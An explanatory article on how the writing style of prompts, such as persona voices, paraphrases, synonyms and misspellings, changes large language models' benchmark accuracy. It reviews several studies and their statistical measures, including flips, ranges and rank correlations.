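# How the writing style of prompts changes the benchmark accuracy of large language models

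## What writing style is and how its effect on accuracy is measured

A large language model is a program that produces text in reply to text. Developers compare these models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or programming tasks with known answers. They usually report accuracy, the share of the set that a model gets right. Writing style is the way someone words a request, including vocabulary, sentence structure, tone, formality, dialect and spelling. People who use these models write in many styles, but most benchmarks contain only one, so researchers have begun to measure how much a model's accuracy changes when they change the style of the questions without changing their content.

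### Items, templates and scores

A benchmark consists of items, each of which is a question or programming task together with its accepted answer or the tests that a correct program must pass. The tester inserts each item's text into a prompt template, which contains fixed instructions and layout. A multiple-choice template might consist of the sentence "Answer with A, B, C or D", the word "Question:", a gap for the item's text, and the word "Answer:". The model replies to the completed prompt, and a marking procedure, such as a string-matching rule or a second model acting as judge, scores the reply as 1 or 0. Accuracy is the mean of these scores over all N items, as defined in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025). For programming tasks, the usual score is pass@1, the share of tasks whose first generated solution passes all the tests.

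A published score is normally based on one wording of each question. The dataset stores a single text for each question, and its makers usually supply a single template per task so that later models take the same test. Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, found this arrangement in MMLU, BIG-bench and HELM, three widely used benchmark collections. Another reason for using one wording is that each additional one requires rerunning the whole test and checking that the answers are still the same.

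*Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (Truong, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) describes the text of prominent benchmarks as formal and standardised, closer to exam papers or technical documentation than to what people type into a chat window. This raises a problem of external validity, which *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) defines as whether evidence extends to the populations, circumstances, time periods and workflows in which people will use a system. A model that answers 90% of edited exam questions correctly may not do as well when a hurried student types the same questions on a phone.

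### Information, style and layout

Rewording a benchmark item can change its information, style, and layout. Information means the facts and conditions that determine the correct answer. Style is the choice of words and how they are put together. Layout is mostly set by the template and includes line breaks, labels such as "Question:", the capitalization of those labels, and the numbering of answer options. A study of writing style tries to change the style while keeping the information and layout the same.

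The following invented item has the answer 11:05 a.m. in all four of its wordings.

| Style | Wording |
|---|---|
| Formal | A train departs at 9:40 a.m. and the journey lasts 85 minutes. At what time does the train arrive? |
| Casual | so my train goes at 9:40 am and it takes 85 mins, when do i get in? |
| Hesitant | Sorry, I'm not very good at this, but if a train leaves at 9:40 a.m. and takes 85 minutes, could you perhaps tell me when it might arrive? |
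| Misspelled | A trian leaves at 9:40 a.m. and the jorney takes 85 mintues. What time dose it arive? |

Even small changes to the facts would spoil the comparison. If the hesitant writer had said "about 85 minutes, I think", the duration would have been uncertain, and 11:05 would no longer be the only defensible answer. A typing error that changed 9:40 to 9:04 would have created a different problem.

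*The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026) counts a rewrite as faithful if a reader who never saw the original would reach the same answer from the rewrite alone. "Half an hour" may therefore replace "30 minutes", but "72 hours" may not replace "8 days". Whether a rewrite passes this test depends on the question. In one passage that Truong and colleagues had a model rewrite in a casual voice, a neighbour bought her house "a while back" instead of "last October". The change does not affect a question about which Chinese phrase the narrator learns first, but it would remove the information needed to answer a question about when the neighbour bought the house.

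Studies also differ in which changes they group with style. Thakur and colleagues' rewrites include changes to politeness and tone, but also unit conversions, reordered paragraphs and format changes, so an average over all of them mixes the effects of style and layout.

### Early work on templates

Two early studies changed the prompt template but kept the test items the same. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied only formatting details such as punctuation, spacing, capitals and the numbering of options, in prompts that contained a few solved examples. In the most extreme case, the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an open model that Meta released in 2023, differed by 76 percentage points between two equivalent layouts. The median gap was 7.5 points.

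Mizrahi and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to generate an average of more than 200 paraphrases of the instruction for each task, then discarded the faulty ones by hand. They compared how the models ranked under each remaining paraphrase. In 15 of 25 tasks, at least one pair of paraphrases produced mostly opposite rankings.

The models in both experiments are now several generations old, so the results may not apply to current models. The experiments also provide little direct evidence about the effect of users' writing styles, because a developer writes the template once, whereas every user writes their own request. Later studies therefore rewrite the item, for instance by giving a model a persona (a short description of an imagined person) and asking it to rewrite the question in that person's voice.

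### Measures of style sensitivity

Suppose a model scores 72% on a benchmark in its original formal wording, 70% in casual wording, 63% in hesitant wording and 65% with misspellings. The simplest summary is the mean change from the original. The three rewritten versions lose 2, 9 and 7 points, an average of 6. This mean can hide large effects, because gains from one style offset losses from another.

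The range is the difference in accuracy between the best and the worst style, here 9 points. It can only stay the same or grow as the tester tries more wordings, so ranges from studies with different numbers of wordings are hard to compare. Sclar and colleagues, who call the range the spread, estimated that about 17% of their tasks would gain at least 5 points of spread if one sampled 20 layouts instead of 10. The standard deviation across styles, which is the typical distance of a style's accuracy from the average of all styles, depends less on the number of wordings. In the example it is about 3.6 points.

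Rank correlation measures how similarly two wordings of a benchmark rank a set of models. Kendall's tau checks whether the two wordings put each pair of models in the same order, then divides the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements by the number of pairs. If formal questions rank four models A, B, C, D and casual questions rank them A, C, B, D, then five of the six pairs agree and one does not, so tau is 4/6, or 0.67. Spearman's rho, which uses the differences in rank, is 0.8 for the same two lists, so a tau from one study can't be compared directly with a rho from another. Both equal 1 for identical orders and -1 for reversed ones. If every model's accuracy drops by ten points, the ranking doesn't change and both measures still equal 1.

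A drop in accuracy can also be reported either in percentage points or as a percentage of the starting score. Truong and colleagues report that Qwen-3-32b, an open model from Alibaba, scored 0.18 on data-science programming tasks in the writing styles that suited the tested models best and 0.12 in those that suited them worst, a fall of 6 points, or 33%. On a set of commonsense questions, the same model fell from 0.78 to 0.73, which is 5 points but only about 6%. The same drop in points is a larger percentage when the starting score is lower. Studies sometimes confuse the two units. Mizrahi and colleagues write that one model's performance fell by 28% when "lacks" replaced "excludes" in an instruction, but their data show a drop of 0.28 in accuracy, which is 28 points.

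### Flips, and a ten-item example

All of these measures start from averages over items, and an average can stay the same even when individual answers change. A flip is an item that a model answers correctly in one wording and wrongly in another. Suppose a model answers a ten-item benchmark twice, first with the items worded formally and then with them worded casually.

| Items | Formal wording | Casual wording |
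|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | right | right |
| 6 and 7 | right | wrong |
| 8 and 9 | wrong | right |
| 10 | wrong | wrong |
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% |

Four of the ten items flipped, two from wrong to right (gains) and two from right to wrong (losses), so the mean change and the range are both zero. Accuracy in the new wording equals accuracy in the old wording plus (gains − losses)/N, which here is 70% + (2 − 2)/10 = 70%. *Displacement Is Not Direction* (2026), a study of compressed models, also splits score changes into the number of flips and their direction.

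Thakur and colleagues derive two more figures from such a table. Best-case accuracy counts an item as correct if the model gets it right in at least one wording, which gives 90% here. Worst-case accuracy counts an item as correct only if the model gets it right in every wording, which gives 50%. These figures are the upper and lower limits of the model's accuracy on the ten items, and neither predicts the accuracy a single user would see. Worst-case accuracy becomes very strict when there are many wordings. Thakur and colleagues tested about 20 rewrites per problem on average, and the model fails a problem if it gets any one of them wrong.

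The word "flips" comes from research on compression, which stores a model's weights with less precision to save memory. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) found that compressed models often kept their accuracy to within a point or two while up to 13.6% of their answers switched between right and wrong. It is surprising that the switches in each direction nearly cancel, since a four-option question has three wrong options and only one right one. They explain this by the model's confidence. When a model is right, the probability it gives to its top option is usually well above that of the runner-up, so a small disturbance seldom changes the answer. Wrong answers have narrower margins and change about twice as often or more, and more than a third of those changes land on the correct option. The mechanism may also apply to rewording, which disturbs the probabilities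 too, but Dutta and colleagues tested only compression.

*One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026), which studies reordered answer options, also finds flips mainly in items where the two leading options are close. It adds that a low flip rate does not prove high accuracy, because an item that keeps the same wrong answer never flips.

*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) tested four models on eleven datasets, with 5 to 15 templates per dataset, and compared the range of the dataset averages across templates with the average range for single items. The range of the dataset averages can never exceed the average item range, and the two are equal only if the same template is best, and the same template worst, for every item. On average, 54% of the item-level variation did not show up in the dataset averages; in the ten-item example, the figure would be 100%.

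Some models give different answers when asked the same question twice, which Wang calls prediction noise, so a few of the four flips might have occurred even if the tester had repeated the formal version. To reduce this noise, testers can switch off random sampling, as Thakur and colleagues did, or average over several answers per question.

The measured change in accuracy also depends partly on which items the benchmark happens to contain. Wang recommends comparing results item by item, which is easy in style studies because both versions share the same items. Each item then contributes +1, −1 or 0 to the change in accuracy, and when gains and losses balance, the standard error of the change is the square root of the flip rate divided by N. For 1,000 items, the standard error is 2 percentage points at a flip rate of 40% and about 0.6 at a flip rate of 4%. A three-point drop would therefore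 be unremarkable at the 40% flip rate but would be hard to attribute to chance at 4%.

Studies also define a flip differently. Dutta and colleagues exclude changes from one wrong answer to another, and report that including them would raise their multiple-choice flip counts by 20 to 40%. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) count every changed answer.

Their paper also shows why tests of style need a control. When they swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, DeepSeek-R1, an open Chinese model, changed its answer in 14.9% of cases. Merely paraphrasing a sentence in each question changed 14.1% of the answers, and the difference between the two rates is too small to distinguish from chance, so the result is not evidence of sensitivity to gender. Any edit to a text also brings incidental changes of wording. The hesitant question about the train, for example,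 is longer than the formal one, opens with an apology and uses different verbs. Before blaming hesitancy for a wrong answer, a tester would need to know how often a neutral rewrite of similar extent also causes one.

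## Questions rewritten in the voices of different people

Truong and colleagues included a control of this kind in their study of persona rewriting, presented at the language-processing conference EMNLP in November 2025. They had a language model rewrite the items of three benchmarks in 1,200 imagined voices, and once more in Standard American English, then compared how well ten models did on each version.

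### The three benchmarks

For *CoQA*, Reddy, Chen and Manning (2018) paired crowdworkers to hold conversations about short passages, with one asking questions and the other answering, and collected 127,000 questions. Many questions make sense only in sequence. In a conversation about an 80th birthday, one worker asks whether the woman expects visitors, then "How many?", then "Who?" The answers average 2.7 words, and two thirds of them appear in the passage if one ignores punctuation and capitals. Reddy and colleagues scored answers by their word overlap with accepted answers, and people scored 88.8 out of 100. Truong and colleagues instead used cosine similarity, which measures how closely two texts match after both are converted into lists of numbers. A perfect match scores 1.

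*Cosmos QA* (Huang, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) tests everyday inference with about 35,600 four-option questions that crowdworkers wrote about paragraphs from personal blogs. In one paragraph, a writer describes how humbling it is to need help getting dressed and tying shoes, and the model must pick the likely reason the writer needs help, which is a physical disability. More than 83% of the correct answers do not appear in the paragraph.

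*DS-1000* (Lai, Li and colleagues, 2022) contains 1,000 data science programming tasks adapted from 451 questions on the programming forum Stack Overflow, so the original questions are already less formal than an exam paper. A task has about 140 words of description and some code with a gap for the model to fill. The resulting program must pass the tests and, in about a fifth of the tasks, also use or avoid particular commands, such as loops.

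### From persona to rewritten item

Truong and colleagues started from 100 base personas, such as "a tour guide in Minnesota" or a factory worker who distrusts the COVID-19 vaccine. They combined each persona with 12 social attributes, one at a time, to create 1,200 voices. The attributes concern age, education and native language, and include "elderly", "teenager" and "less than high school-educated". They told the rewriting model that it was the person described and asked it to put a text into its own words, keeping the key information and adding nothing.

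For CoQA and CosmosQA, only the passages were rewritten. The questions and accepted answers kept their original wording. The experiment therefore tests how well a model reads a passage in another person's voice, which is related to but different from how well it understands a question that such a person types.

The answering models saw only the rewritten text, with no description of the persona. By contrast, *Who's Asking?* (Akpinar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) left factual questions unchanged and put a self-description in front of them. For example, an aspiring shipbroker asks which university a German biologist studied medicine at. These irrelevant introductions also led models to give wrong answers, but they test a different weakness because they add information to the prompt without changing the style of the question.

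Truong and colleagues used two open models, Google's Gemma-3-27b and Qwen-3-32b, to rewrite the prompts and check that the accepted answers still held. Gemma-3-27b refused to rewrite 21% of the CosmosQA prompts and 10% of the DS-1000 prompts, but none from CoQA. For the check, both models read each rewrite with a question and its accepted answer, and judged whether the answer followed from the text. The main results leave out rewrites on which the two models disagreed.

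To find reliable checkers, the team altered 77 CoQA answers by hand, such as by inserting "not" or swapping a name. Qwen-3-32b rejected all the altered answers, while Gemma-3-27b accepted 13% of them. A CoQA passage stayed in the test if the answers to at least 75% of its questions still followed from it, so up to a quarter of the answers might not. The team reports similar results when it removed failing questions individually.

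Filtering can distort a model's score because easy items may survive it more often than hard ones. Suppose half of a benchmark's items are easy and half are hard, and a model gets 90% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones right, or 70% overall. If all the easy items survive but only half of the hard ones do, the model's accuracy rises to 77% even though the model hasn't improved. To correct for this, Truong and colleagues sorted the original items into ten difficulty groups by the average score of all ten models. They then calculated the score s_k on the surviving items in each group k and weighted it by n_k / n, the group's share of the original items. The corrected score is the sum of (n_k / n) × s_k over all groups. In the example, this gives 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 50% = 70%. The correction works if the surviving hard items resemble the lost ones, but it cannot repair a rewrite that dropped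 a fact.

The study has two baselines, the original text and a rewrite by a persona "well-versed in standard American English". Comparing the two shows the effect of machine rewriting, and comparing the standard rewrite with another voice shows the effect of that voice. Most of the reported changes are measured from the standard rewrite.

### How far the scores moved

The ten models came from four families: Gemma-3, Llama (versions 3 and 4), Phi-4 and Qwen-3. Their scores varied considerably between voices. The table gives the range of scores across voices for the least to the most sensitive model, the average gap between the best and worst quarters of voices, and Qwen-3-32b's scores in those two quarters.

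| Benchmark | Range across voices | Average gap, best to worst quarter | Qwen-3-32b, best quarter | Qwen-3-32b, worst quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA (cosine similarity) | 27–55% | 20% | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| CosmosQA (accuracy) | 9–46% | 11% | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| DS-1000 (accuracy) | 43–80% | 28% | 0.18 | 0.12 |

The main text of the paper gives the average gaps as "20, 11, and 28 percentage points", but they are percentages of the starting score. They come from a chart whose caption describes relative change, and a model that starts at 0.18 cannot lose 28 points. On the original texts, scores reached about 0.35 on CoQA, 0.41 on DS-1000, and 0.80 on CosmosQA. A 28% loss is about 11 points for a model that solves 41% of the tasks and 5 points for one that solves 18%. The weakest model, Gemma-3-1b, solved only about 3% of the original DS-1000 tasks, so a handful of tasks could change its relative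 score enormously, and Truong and colleagues treat it as a probable outlier. For CosmosQA, the main text gives 11% as the average gap, but an appendix gives it as the largest.

The CoQA scores measure similarity to accepted answers that are two or three words long. A full sentence containing the right name probably scores low, so a similarity of 0.14 does not mean that Qwen-3-32b got 86% of the questions wrong. A fall from 0.14 to 0.12 could therefore come from longer or differently worded answers as well as from wrong ones.

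Some of the range across voices is prediction noise, because the models answered with random sampling. If a model had an 18% chance of solving each of 1,000 tasks, the standard deviation of its score would be √(0.18 × 0.82 / 1,000), or 1.2 points. The best and worst of 1,200 runs would then typically differ by about 8 points, which is 44% of its expected score of 18%. A real model's score varies less than this because the model solves some tasks nearly every time and others never, but the range on DS-1000 must still include a fair amount of noise.

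The gap between quarters is more reliable, because each quarter averages over 300 voices. It is still biased upwards, because the team sorted the voices into quarters by their scores, which produces a gap even when the differences are due to chance. Sorting on results from ten models and three benchmarks reduces this bias. Using half the items to sort the voices and the other half to measure the gap would remove most of it.

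Truong and colleagues suggest that harder tasks are more sensitive to style, since DS-1000 had the widest spread and CosmosQA the narrowest. But that order depends on measuring losses relative to the starting scores. In absolute terms, Qwen-3-32b lost more on CosmosQA (0.05) than on CoQA (0.02). The three benchmarks also differ in subject, format and scoring, so it is hard to attribute the differences in sensitivity to difficulty.

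CosmosQA may also be less sensitive to rewording because the passage matters less there. Huang and colleagues trained BERT, an early language model, to answer the questions with and without the passage. It scored 67.1% with the passage and 55.9% without it, compared with 25% for guessing. If a model can answer that many correctly from the question and options alone, rewording the passage can affect only the rest. BERT had trained on thousands of CosmosQA questions and may have learned patterns in the options that a general model would miss, so the models in the persona study might answer fewer questions without the passage.

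### Which voices did badly

Fourteen voices ranked in the bottom quarter for at least six of the ten models on all three benchmarks. Truong and colleagues count nine of these as "less than high school-educated" and four as elderly, but their printed list contains eight and five. The remaining voice is a native English speaker from a small town who has not travelled much and enjoys meat and potato stew. Each attribute belongs to one voice in twelve, so 14 voices drawn at random would include about one of each kind. Low education also stands out in the larger set, with losses of up to 25% relative to the standard rewrite.

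The attribute mattered more than the rest of the description. On CosmosQA, changing the attribute on a single base persona moved Llama-3-8b's accuracy by up to 12 points, while accuracy varied by only 9 points across the 100 base personas without attributes. *PersonaFactory* (Doan, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026), a later study, suggests why. In it, a model rewrote 800 prompts using different kinds of persona descriptions. With a 13-word description of who the person was, a model judge found the persona's style in 5.5% of the rewrites, hardly more than the 3.1% it found without a persona. With a 280-word profile that also specified punctuation, abbreviations and typing habits, the figure rose to 69.2%. A job or a hobby gives a rewriter little idea of how someone writes, while "less than high school-educated" is close to an instruction to write simply. Doan and colleagues told their rewriter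 to keep persona traits subtle, so short descriptions may have had more effect in the earlier study.

To find out what the poor voices had in common, Truong and colleagues measured the language of the rewritten CoQA passages.

| Feature | Best voices | Worst voices | Standard rewrite | Original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading ease (higher is easier) | 47.6 | 67.9 | 45.4 | 64.2 |
| US school grade level | 11.5 | 8.1 | 11.9 | 8.8 |
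| Words per sentence | 19.8 | 17.3 | 20.1 | 17.9 |
| Nouns, share of words | 29% | 25% | 29% | 25% |
| Verbs, share of words | 16% | 19% | 16% | 15% |

Questions rewritten in the voices that led to the highest accuracy had longer words, longer sentences and more nouns, as academic prose does. Those in the voices that led to the lowest accuracy were written at a middle-school level and had slightly more hedges, such as "may" and "roughly", at about seven per 1,000 words compared with six.

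The last column makes the result harder to interpret. The original CoQA passages, many of which come from children's stories and school exams, are nearly as easy to read as the worst voices. The standard rewrite raised their reading level by about three school grades, so it is not a neutral control. If simple prose confuses models, they should also have trouble with the original passages. Comparing the worst voices with the originals would test this better than comparing them with the standard rewrite, but the originals have an advantage because the accepted answers reuse their words.

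Grammatical errors may also lower accuracy. Truong and colleagues write that the rewrites are in grammatically correct American English, which they confirmed partly by inspection. Yet the casual rewrite about the neighbour and her house, from one of the worst-scoring voices, contains the phrase "talks English good". When asked for the first phrase the narrator learns, the model answered "ni hao" (Chinese for "hello"), which the narrator already knew. The correct answer was "thank you".

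### Agreement between models

A style that is hard in itself should lower the accuracy of many models. One can test this by calculating how often the models' bad results would coincide by chance. By definition, a quarter of the voices fall in the bottom quarter for any one model. If the models were independent, the chance that a given voice does so for at least six of ten models would be the sum, for k from 6 to 10, of C(10, k) × 0.25^k × 0.75^(10−k), where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k models from ten. The total is about 2%, or 24 of 1,200 voices.

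Truong and colleagues found between 7% and 20%, depending on the benchmark, or roughly 84 to 240 of the 1,200 voices. Ten voices on CoQA and three on DS-1000 were in the bottom quarter for all ten models. If the models failed independently, even one such voice would appear in only about one in a thousand such experiments (1,200 × 0.25^10 = 0.001), so their failures are clearly not independent. Llama-4-Scout, the largest of the ten, did badly with nearly all of the 14 voices, so the problem is not confined to small or old models.

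Whether the same voices hurt different models depends on the benchmark. Each model has one score for each of the 1,200 voices, and the Pearson correlation, which runs from -1 to 1, measures how closely two models' scores rise and fall together. Overall it was 0.84 on CoQA, 0.44 on DS-1000 and 0.07 on CosmosQA. A voice that hurts one model on CoQA therefore usually hurts the others too, while one model's scores on CosmosQA barely help predict another's.

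The CosmosQA figure undercuts the paper's claim that certain styles lower scores "irrespective" of model and task, though the claim fits CoQA well and DS-1000 fairly well. Truong and colleagues suggest that each model has developed its own way of reasoning about the everyday situations in CosmosQA. A simpler explanation is that style had so little effect on CosmosQA scores that most of the variation between voices was noise, which would not correlate across models.

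The remaining evidence for the cross-task claim is the 14 voices that did badly on all three benchmarks. If results on the benchmarks were unrelated, and the share of poor voices were 20% on two of them and 7% on the third, about three voices would appear on all three lists by chance (1,200 × 0.20 × 0.20 × 0.07 = 3.4). Fourteen is well above that, though it is only about 1% of the voices. It is also unclear how the team compiled the list of 14. The text describes voices that ranked low on each benchmark, but the caption refers to average performance across the three, and a very bad result on CoQA alone might be enough to lower a voice's average.

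The models may also agree because they all received the same rewritten passages. A defect in a passage could therefore affect all ten. For instance, the rewrite about the neighbour also leaves out the daughter's name and changes an iPad to a tablet. If the accepted answer were the name or "an iPad", every model would lose marks, and the loss would look like an effect of the writing style.

This explanation fits the correlations at least as well as the other one. Agreement was highest on CoQA, where most answers are words from the original passage, and lowest on CosmosQA, where most answers are not in the passage. Rewrites in strongly marked voices are also the most likely to lose information. In the test by Doan and colleagues, rewrites kept the user's request in 99.8% of cases with the 13-word descriptions and in 96.1% with the detailed profiles that changed the style most. The chance calculation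 therefore rules out luck, but it doesn't show whether the style was difficult or the rewriting damaged the text. Having several unrelated models, or people, write the same voice would help, because they would be unlikely to all leave out the same facts.

### Paraphrases by age and gender

*Exploring Robustness of LLMs to Paraphrasing Based on Sociodemographic Factors* (Arora, Karimi and Flek, 2025) reports an earlier, smaller experiment with six fixed groups. It used SocialIQA, a benchmark of commonsense questions about social situations with three options each. Llama-2-13b rewrote the short context of 1,954 items in a male, a female and a gender-ambiguous style, and in the styles of people under 20, between 20 and 60, and over 60. The questions and options stayed the same. Llama-2-13b and Mistral-7b then answered each version, both with no solved examples in the prompt and with two. The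 option to which a model gave the highest probability counted as its answer.

| Style of the context | Llama-2, no examples | Llama-2, two examples | Mistral, no examples | Mistral, two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.88% | 62.42% | 66.37% | 71.44% |
| Male | 57.58% | 63.15% | 64.27% | 67.50% |
| Female | 56.80% | 63.66% | 63.76% | 69.03% |
| Gender-ambiguous | 56.19% | 61.66% | 64.38% | 66.78% |
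| Under 20 | 54.63% | 61.77% | 63.97% | 67.09% |
| 20 to 60 | 57.72% | 64.68% | 65.50% | 68.88% |
| Over 60 | 56.75% | 63.05% | 65.45% | 68.16% |

When the prompts included no examples, every paraphrased version scored below the original. The largest loss was 3.25 points, for Llama-2 with the youngest style. If a fifth of the answers changed between right and wrong from one version to another, the standard error of the difference would be about 1 point (√(0.2 / 1,954)). This loss is therefore probably real, but the losses of a few tenths of a point in the male and middle-aged styles could easily be due to chance.

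Adding a couple of examples to the prompt raised accuracy everywhere, and Arora and colleagues conclude that it improves performance dramatically. But the examples did not make Mistral less sensitive to style. Its losses grew in five of the six styles, including from 2 points to 4.7 in the gender-ambiguous style. Llama-2 with two examples did better on four of the six paraphrases than on the original.

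The youngest and the gender-ambiguous styles were also the least predictable to GPT-2, an older model that Arora and colleagues used as an outside measure. They take this as a sign that models handle informal, expressive language less well. Their paraphrases are rather extreme examples of such language. In one, a character goes to Mexico for "serious chillaxation", and the word "totally" occurs 753 times in the youngest set.

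They also checked by hand some of the paraphrases that models got wrong. When a model failed only on the female version, 36% of the paraphrases were faulty, mostly because Llama-2 had added something to the story, often an act of kindness or politeness. When a model failed only on the male version, 13% were faulty. Part of the apparent effect of a "female" style therefore comes from changes to the facts. After Llama-2 redid the paraphrases that had strayed from the original meaning, its accuracy on the female style rose by about 1 point. Its accuracy on the youngest style did not recover, so lost meaning is a less likely explanation there.

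These losses are similar in size to Qwen-3-32b's 5-point loss on CosmosQA, another commonsense benchmark. Elderly voices led to some of the lowest accuracy in the persona study, but in the other study the over-60 style lowered the accuracy of Llama-2 and Mistral by only about a point when the prompts contained no examples.

### Personas and the people they describe

The studies may disagree about older writers because different models wrote the texts. Llama-2 gave people over 60 a fairly formal storytelling style with words such as "lovely", "dear" and "delightful", and the rewriter in the persona study may not have used the same style. Truong and colleagues write that their personas do not represent how demographic groups write in the real world, and that the experiment examines how models respond to their own assumptions about such groups. The low scores of "less than high school-educated"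 voices are therefore evidence about the texts a model produces when it gets that label. People who left school early may write differently from those texts, and they also differ from one another.

Arora and colleagues indirectly compared their paraphrases with human writing. They used a word list that predicts gender from social media posts to check whether the female version of a sentence scored as more female than the male version. It did in 72% of a sample of pairs, where chance would give 50%. When they described the supposed traits of male and female writing in the prompt, the share fell to 64%.

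Casual writing, which benchmarks mostly lack, seems to be the hardest kind to imitate. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) compares text from language models with samples from more than 400 real authors. The models came close to an author's style in news and email but did worse on informal blogs and forums. Doan and colleagues wrote much longer profiles, which produced more convincing imitations. In a small blind test, experts could tell these rewrites from real chat messages only 55% of the time. But the rewrites used emoji more often than real users do, and a trained classifier could still tell them from the human messages they were based on.

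## Questions paraphrased without changing the answer

A persona changes many features of a text at once, and the rewriting model has to guess how the imagined person writes. Several studies use a simpler procedure. They have a model paraphrase each question without imitating anyone, then compare accuracy on the original and paraphrased questions.

### Six multiple-choice benchmarks

In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) paraphrased almost 53,000 questions from six benchmarks and gave them to 34 models. ARC-Challenge, SciQ and OpenBookQA contain science questions, and MMLU covers 57 subjects from history to computer science. RACE contains reading comprehension questions from school English exams. In HellaSwag, the model must choose the sentence that best continues a short scene. Every question has four answer options.

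GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote five paraphrases of each question. The wording and order of the answer options stayed the same. A model's answer was the option number to which it gave the highest probability, so random sampling did not affect its answer.

For each model, Lunardi and colleagues counted how many different answers it gave to the six wordings of a question. On average, 70 to 85% of questions got the same answer every time, depending on the benchmark. Most of the rest got two different answers, while 1.6% to 4.8% of questions got three and fewer than 1% got all four.

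These averages include some models that could hardly have changed their answers. Six of the 34 have nearly identical scores of 23% on MMLU, 25% on HellaSwag and 27% on OpenBookQA. A model would get such scores by choosing the same option number every time. If those six never changed an answer, the other 28 changed theirs on about 18 to 36% of questions.

To test whether accuracy fell, the team made 1,000 versions of each benchmark, randomly choosing one of the six wordings for each question. On MMLU, 28 models scored higher on the original than on the typical random version, five scored about the same and one scored lower. The other benchmarks gave similar results. These counts show that accuracy usually fell, but not by how much. The MMLU test set has about 14,000 questions, so scores on the random versions differ by only a fraction of a point, and even a half-point loss would be easy to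 detect.

Accuracy across all models and benchmarks averaged about 58.5% on the original questions and 54% on the paraphrases, a loss of 4 to 5 points. This estimate is rough because the average for the original questions probably includes some training questions that the average for the paraphrases leaves out. The first and fifth paraphrases both averaged 54%. When the models reasoned through each question in writing five times and took a majority vote, accuracy usually rose by less than 3%, and their answers became less consistent across wordings.

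The evidence that the paraphrases kept their meaning is weak. Lunardi and colleagues point out that the number of different answers rises steadily as they add paraphrases, in any order. But adding a paraphrase can never lower that number, and faulty paraphrases would raise it too. Lunardi and colleagues also told GPT-4o mini to complete sentence fragments "in a natural way", which is risky for HellaSwag, where the tested model must choose how an unfinished text continues.

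*LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (Navarro Carranza, 2025) checked the size of the loss in a smaller experiment, using about 300 questions from each of the two parts of ARC, Easy and Challenge. Two open models, each with about seven billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), answered questions that the other had paraphrased, so neither was tested on text in its own style.

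| Answering model | Questions | Original | Paraphrased | Loss before rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | ARC-Easy | 90% | 84% | 6 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ARC-Challenge | 89% | 83% | 7 points |
| Mistral-7B | ARC-Easy | 84% | 74% | 10 points |
| Mistral-7B | ARC-Challenge | 75% | 69% | 6 points |

If 15% of the answers flipped, the standard error of each loss would be about 2.2 points (√(0.15 / 300)). The test therefore can't distinguish a loss of 6 points from one of 10, but four losses this large would be unlikely to occur by chance. When a paraphrase failed the automatic checks three times, Navarro Carranza used the original question instead, which makes the measured loss smaller. But a manual inspection found paraphrases that added or omitted information, which probably makes the measured loss larger.

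### Questions with open answers

Multiple-choice questions limit how much an answer can vary. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 13 models write their own answers to questions from four benchmarks: GSM8K (grade-school maths), MATH-500 (harder maths), SimpleQA (obscure facts) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions).

They also took more care over the paraphrases, which GPT-4.1-mini wrote. One filter removed near copies of the original questions. GPT-4.1-mini then checked that both versions asked for the same information, and another model checked that each version implied the other. People compared about 1,250 of the remaining pairs and judged that the two questions asked the same thing in 92 to 98% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

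All 13 models scored lower on the paraphrased GSM8K problems, by 3.3 to 6.4 points. The average loss was 5.2 points, close to the loss on multiple-choice questions. On TruthfulQA, five models improved and the average loss was less than one point.

GPT-4.1's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 94.0% to 89.7% on paraphrased problems, but it was 93.6% when Faghih and colleagues took the model's most common result across all wordings of each problem. The model still solved nearly all of these problems in most wordings and failed on scattered paraphrases. A small number of faulty paraphrases would produce the same pattern, and people rejected 2 to 8% of the pairs they checked, so rewriting errors could account for much of a five-point loss.

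They also report mismatch rates of more than 20%. A mismatch means that the result for the original wording of a question differed from the most common result across wordings. On the two factual benchmarks, an answer can be correct, incorrect or "not attempted", so a mismatch can occur without either result being correct. Qwen3-1.7B had a mismatch rate of 21.8% on SimpleQA but answered only about 1% of the questions correctly, so nearly all of its mismatches must have been between a wrong answer and no answer.

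### Synonyms and sentence structure

A paraphrase usually changes both the words and their order. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (Kostić, Fallon and colleagues, 2026) made these changes separately. For one version of each item, Llama-3.3-70B replaced words with synonyms. For the other, a grammar parser identified the structural changes a sentence allowed, such as from active to passive, and Llama made one of them while keeping the words.

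Replacing words in MMLU with synonyms lowered the accuracy of 23 models by an average of 7.72 points, while changing sentence structure lowered it by 1.64. Kostić and colleagues conclude that models depend more on familiar words than on grammar. But their synonym version also changed the answer options. In one question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow, the correct option, "Hierarchy of needs", became "Ladder of necessities". The original phrase is the established name of Maslow's theory, and the question mostly tests whether the model recognises it, so replacing it changes the information in the item as well as the style.

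The results on SQuAD, where models find answers in Wikipedia passages, support this explanation. The rewriter had to leave the answer intact in that benchmark. Scores for word overlap with the correct answer fell by 3.38 points with synonyms and by 2.72 with changes of structure. The gap between the two kinds of paraphrase was therefore only 0.66 points, much smaller than on MMLU.

### Gains and losses in BenchDrift

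All these rewrites stay fairly close to the original. Thakur and colleagues used a much wider range in their BenchDrift tests. They tested eight open models with 7 to 34 billion parameters on 500 items from each of GSM8K, MMLU and MATH-Hard (a set of difficult maths problems).

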